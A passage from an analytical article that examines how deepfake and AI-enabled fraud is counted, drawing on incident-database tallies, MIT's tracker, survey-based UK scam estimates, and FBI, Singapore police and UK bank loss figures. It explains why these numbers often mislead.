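The editors added 101 incident IDs from August to October 2025, going by the range Atherton gives. They added 108 in the next three months, 109 from February to April 2026, and 148 from May to July. Atherton put 22 of the 109 under scams and consumer fraud, and 27 of the 148 under a similar heading. The number of fraud IDs rose by nearly a quarter, but their share fell from 20% to 18%.

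Neither change is reliable evidence about crime. Atherton warns against treating these groups as measures of how often harms occur, because they partly reflect what the editors chose to research. Early in 2026, for example, Atherton searched news sources in southeastern Europe for cases the database had missed. At least nine of the 22 scam IDs concern Albania, Kosovo, Croatia or Bulgaria, and seven of those nine raised the 2026 count even though they are about videos from 2023 or 2024.

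Each incident ID also adds one to the count, regardless of how many victims it covers or how much money they lost. One ID covers the play school owner in Indore who lost about $1,000, and another covers 5,000 Swedish investors. In November 2026 the AI Incident Database featured Incident 1824, a Taiwanese romance scam in which a gang allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million).

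The headings can also mislead. Atherton filed the applicant who posed as a Tokyo IT executive under privacy and identity, so anyone looking for fake job candidates among the scams will miss that case. The scams include a live deepfake of the chief executive of Veriff, an identity verification company, but that attempt dates from May 2025 and the editors added it in mid-2026.

Other archives count differently. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists about 19,000 incidents and hazards gathered from the news, while the AI Incident Database's numbering had reached only 1828 by mid-November 2026. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. An increase in reports may therefore be partly due to more journalists writing about AI.

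An incident count can show that a type of fraud exists, where people have reported it and whether it keeps happening. It also sets a minimum for the number of publicly reported events. It can't give a rate, because nobody knows what fraction of events reaches the database.

### Eleven months out of twelve

According to the Guardian's February article, Simon Mylius, who works on MIT's AI Incident Tracker, calculated that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation had been the largest category in the database in 11 of the previous 12 months.

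The tracker uses a language model to sort each incident in the database's reports into one of seven broad domains and one of 24 subcategories. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of this method. Two people with a background in AI research classified 10 incidents separately, then settled their disagreements, and the team compared eight models' answers with the agreed ones. On the subcategories, some models matched the agreed answers less often than the two people had first matched each other, by about one incident in ten. Only two of the 10 incidents came from the domain for malicious actors, which includes fraud, so the test can't show how well the models recognise fraud.

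Fraud's lead is probably still real, since random mistakes would be unlikely to put the same category first in 11 months. But the largest of 24 categories can hold far less than half of the incidents, since categories of equal size would each hold about 4%. The fraud category also includes frauds that didn't involve a deepfake, and the tracker sorts only incidents that the database's editors have added.

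The tracker's ratings of how serious each harm was also cannot substitute for loss figures. The two reviewers' severity ratings had an agreement score of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### Cybernews's 179 deepfakes

Cybernews, a news site about online security, went through the database's entries for 2025 and grouped them by type. TechRound reports that Cybernews found 346 incidents, of which 179 involved deepfakes and 132 involved fraud. Of the fraud incidents, 107 involved deepfakes.

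The most relevant figure for deepfake fraud is 107, or 31% of the incidents. Counting all 179 deepfakes as fraud overstates the number by about two-thirds, because the other 72 served some other purpose. Even the 107 includes fake relatives and celebrities as well as any fake executives.

The total for 2025 may also have changed since Cybernews counted it. If Cybernews counted incidents by the date they happened, later additions such as the Veriff case would increase the total.

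### The £9.4 billion

The Guardian's article also mentions £9.4 billion of losses in the UK. This figure covers all consumer scams, whether or not they involved AI.

It comes from a survey for the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an organisation that campaigns against online fraud. According to Cifas' *£9.4 billion stolen from UK consumers in a year* (2025), a press release from a British fraud prevention service, the polling company Opinium questioned 2,000 adults between 26 February and 10 March 2025. One in five said that scammers had taken money from them, and the average loss was £878.60. The UK has roughly 54 million adults, so the national estimate is easy to reproduce:

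0.20 × 54 million × £878.60 ≈ £9.5 billion

The total therefore depends on about 400 people's memories of how much they lost. Cifas published it in November 2025, but it covers the 12 months before the survey, most of which fell in 2024.

Shopping scams were the most common type, affecting 45% of victims, and a fraudster can take payment for goods and not send them without using a deepfake. The average also excludes the highest 2–5% of reported losses, which is a sensible way to keep a few extreme answers from distorting it. Because the survey covered consumers, it doesn't measure company payments like those at Arup or in Singapore.

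Other British estimates are far lower. *The ripples of scams*, a study by Strange, Leader and Niblett for the consumer organisation Which?, estimated that scams cost UK adults £960 million over a different 12 months, about a tenth as much. Which? reported that the banks' own total for payment fraud in 2025 was almost £1.3 billion. Underreporting can't easily explain the whole gap, since 77% of the victims in the Cifas survey said they had told their payment service. Differences in what counts as a scam and in how the researchers treated large reported losses probably explain some of it.

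### What police and banks recorded

Official loss figures are better evidence about money than either incident counts or surveys, though they rarely say anything about AI.

| | All recorded losses | Business email compromise | Losses linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2025 | US$20.9 billion | US$3 billion | US$893 million |
| Singapore, 2025 | S$913.1 million | S$35.3 million | Not recorded |
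| Singapore, first half of 2026 | S$410.6 million | S$57.3 million | Not recorded |
| UK banks, 2025 | Almost £1.3 billion | No single category | Not given |

The rows aren't comparable because the FBI counts complaints about all kinds of cybercrime, Singapore's police count scams, and the British figure covers fraud that went through banks.

#### The United States

The FBI's annual report on internet crime first included a section on AI in 2025. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports 22,364 AI-related complaints out of more than a million. They involved US$893 million in losses, about 4.3% of total losses. There are no earlier FBI figures to compare these with, so they can't show growth.

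AI's recorded share of losses from business email compromise is roughly 9% at most, assuming the FBI assigned each loss to one type of crime. A brochure from IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, puts total losses from business email compromise at US$3 billion. Investment fraud accounts for US$632 million of the AI-linked losses, which leaves US$261 million for all other crimes, and business email compromise can account for no more than that.

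This is a share of what victims reported, so it leaves out unreported fraud. PPC Land explains that analysts linked a complaint to AI only if the person who filed it mentioned AI. SecureWorld calls the US$893 million a minimum, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI also thinks the figure could be too low.

That is probably right for AI of every kind, but it is less certain for deepfakes, because a victim might mention AI for another reason. For example, "Quantum AI" is the name of a fraudulent investment platform in several of the database's incidents, and someone who lost money to it could well write "AI" in a complaint without having seen a deepfake. The published totals don't separate such complaints from those about cloned voices and fake faces.

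#### Singapore

Losses from business email compromise in Singapore fell by 60% in 2025, from S$88.5 million to S$35.3 million, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. In the first half of 2026 they reached S$57.3 million, nearly triple the S$19.5 million lost in the first half of 2025, according to the force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*.

One or two very large cases can explain both swings. Asia News Network's *Scam victims in Singapore lose record $1.1 billion in 2024* mentions a commodities company that lost S$57.2 million that year. Without that loss, the 2024 total would have been about S$31 million, and losses would have risen modestly in 2025 instead of falling steeply. In 2026, the company deceived by a fake chairman sent US$36.3 million, or roughly S$47 million. If the police counted that payment as business email compromise,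 losses from all the other cases fell to about S$10 million.

The number of cases is a steadier guide. It barely changed between 2024 and 2025 (368 and 377), then rose from 156 in the first half of 2025 to 262 in the first half of 2026. This 68% increase is the best official sign that fraud against Singapore's companies is spreading, especially as scams of all kinds fell 14% over the same period. But the category includes fake supplier invoices and requests for gift cards, and the police don't say how many cases involved a video call.

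The annual brief describes the kind of story used on the finance director and calls it "relatively new", but it does not count such cases separately.

The losses in these briefs are gross, and according to a footnote, "recovered" money is money the police have frozen, not money returned to victims. The police froze S$97.7 million in the first half of 2026. They probably meant the same thing by "recovered" in the title of their statement on the finance director's case.

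#### The United Kingdom

British banks separate payments that a criminal made from payments that a deceived customer authorised. The second kind, which resembles the Singapore fraud, rose by 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, in 248,070 cases.

UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, also records how fraudsters first contacted victims. Phone calls and texts accounted for 17% of cases but 28% of losses, and email for 1% of cases but 7% of losses. A cloned voice would make some phone frauds easier, but the figures don't show whether anyone used one. Losses from chief executive fraud, the category closest to executive impersonation, fell in 2025.

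Police figures can't simply be added to the banks' because the two systems count different things and some victims must appear in both. Report Fraud's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* puts reported losses from investment fraud alone at £879.8 million, more than the banks recorded for all authorised payment fraud. Reports of investment fraud rose by 31%, which the police attribute only partly to an increase in fraud.

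### Why victims often can't tell

A chat message leaves no obvious sign of whether a person or a program wrote it, and few people record their phone calls. An employee who later calls the real executive learns that someone else gave the order, but not whether the voice came from a clone, a good mimic or a recording. Victims also have less reason to mention AI in a complaint when the clone is more convincing.

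Victims can also wrongly believe that a scammer used a deepfake. People often mistake real voices for fakes, and someone who has just lost money and has read about deepfakes may assume that AI was involved. This error makes official figures too high, while failing to recognize a deepfake makes them too low. Nobody has measured which error is more common among people who report fraud.

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs confirmed in July 2026 that the police do not track reports of deepfakes that impersonate public figures, businesses or government agencies. The ministry's *Number of Scams Perpetuated Through Deepfake Video and Images* (2024) described the number of deepfake scam reports as "not high" but gave no count. Singapore therefore has official trends only for the wider categories that include deepfake fraud.

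### Where the 3,000% came from

Many of the most dramatic figures on deepfake fraud come from companies that sell protection against it. Their data can be useful because they see attacks that never reach the police, but they also profit when customers are worried.

A widely repeated claim is that deepfakes rose by 3,000% in a year. Which?'s *Scam alert* traces it to Onfido, a company that checks people's identities online. Onfido compared deepfake attempts at identity fraud in 2023 with those in 2022. The figure counts attempts, mostly to get past an identity check, so it doesn't measure successful frauds, money lost or fake executives on video calls. It also covers only what Onfido detected, which can rise when Onfido gains customers or improves its detector.

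An increase of 3,000% means 31 times as many. That could be a rise from 10 attempts to 310 or from 10,000 to 310,000, so the percentage means little without the starting number. It is also a poor basis for a forecast. If 1,000 attempts grew 31-fold every year, there would be nearly 30 million after three years. A forecaster has to assume that growth will slow, and the result then depends largely on that assumption.

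Entrust, another security company, bought Onfido in 2024. Later that year Markey and Horswell (2024), in *Rise of Sophisticated Fraud and Deepfakes at Scale*, an article on Entrust's website, wrote that basic methods such as phishing were "quickly giving way" to deepfakes and synthetic identities. Singapore's figures don't support this. Phishing declined there in the first half of 2026 but was still the second most common scam, with 3,104 cases. E-commerce scams were the most common, and 605 of them involved Pokémon cards, more than twice the number of business email compromises of every kind.

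### Whether the problem is larger or smaller than it looks

The best argument that official figures are too low is that a deepfake fraud is counted only if the victim discovers it, reports it, suspects AI and says so, and the police keep a category for it. Companies have good reasons to stay quiet, including embarrassment and worried investors. Fideuram's loss became public seven months after the payments, and only because a newspaper investigated. The size of the undercount is unknown. The Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs says in *Measures to Address Underreporting of Scam Cases* (2025) that it has no estimate of underreporting even for scams in general.

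The best argument that publicity exaggerates the problem is that the press covers a fake chief executive on Zoom but not an ordinary fake invoice, and the same few cases reappear in articles, newsletters and sales material for years. Meanwhile, Singapore's total scam losses fell by 18% in 2025 and again by 18% in the first half of 2026, while AI tools were getting better and cheaper. Deepfakes may have made particular frauds more effective, but they have not stopped the overall decline there.

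Some cases stay hidden, so there are probably more deepfake frauds than the records show. Hidden cases are weaker evidence that AI is responsible for larger losses than the FBI's figure, because that figure already includes the whole loss in every complaint linked to AI. Some of those victims would have paid even without AI, as Medidata did after forged emails and a phone call.
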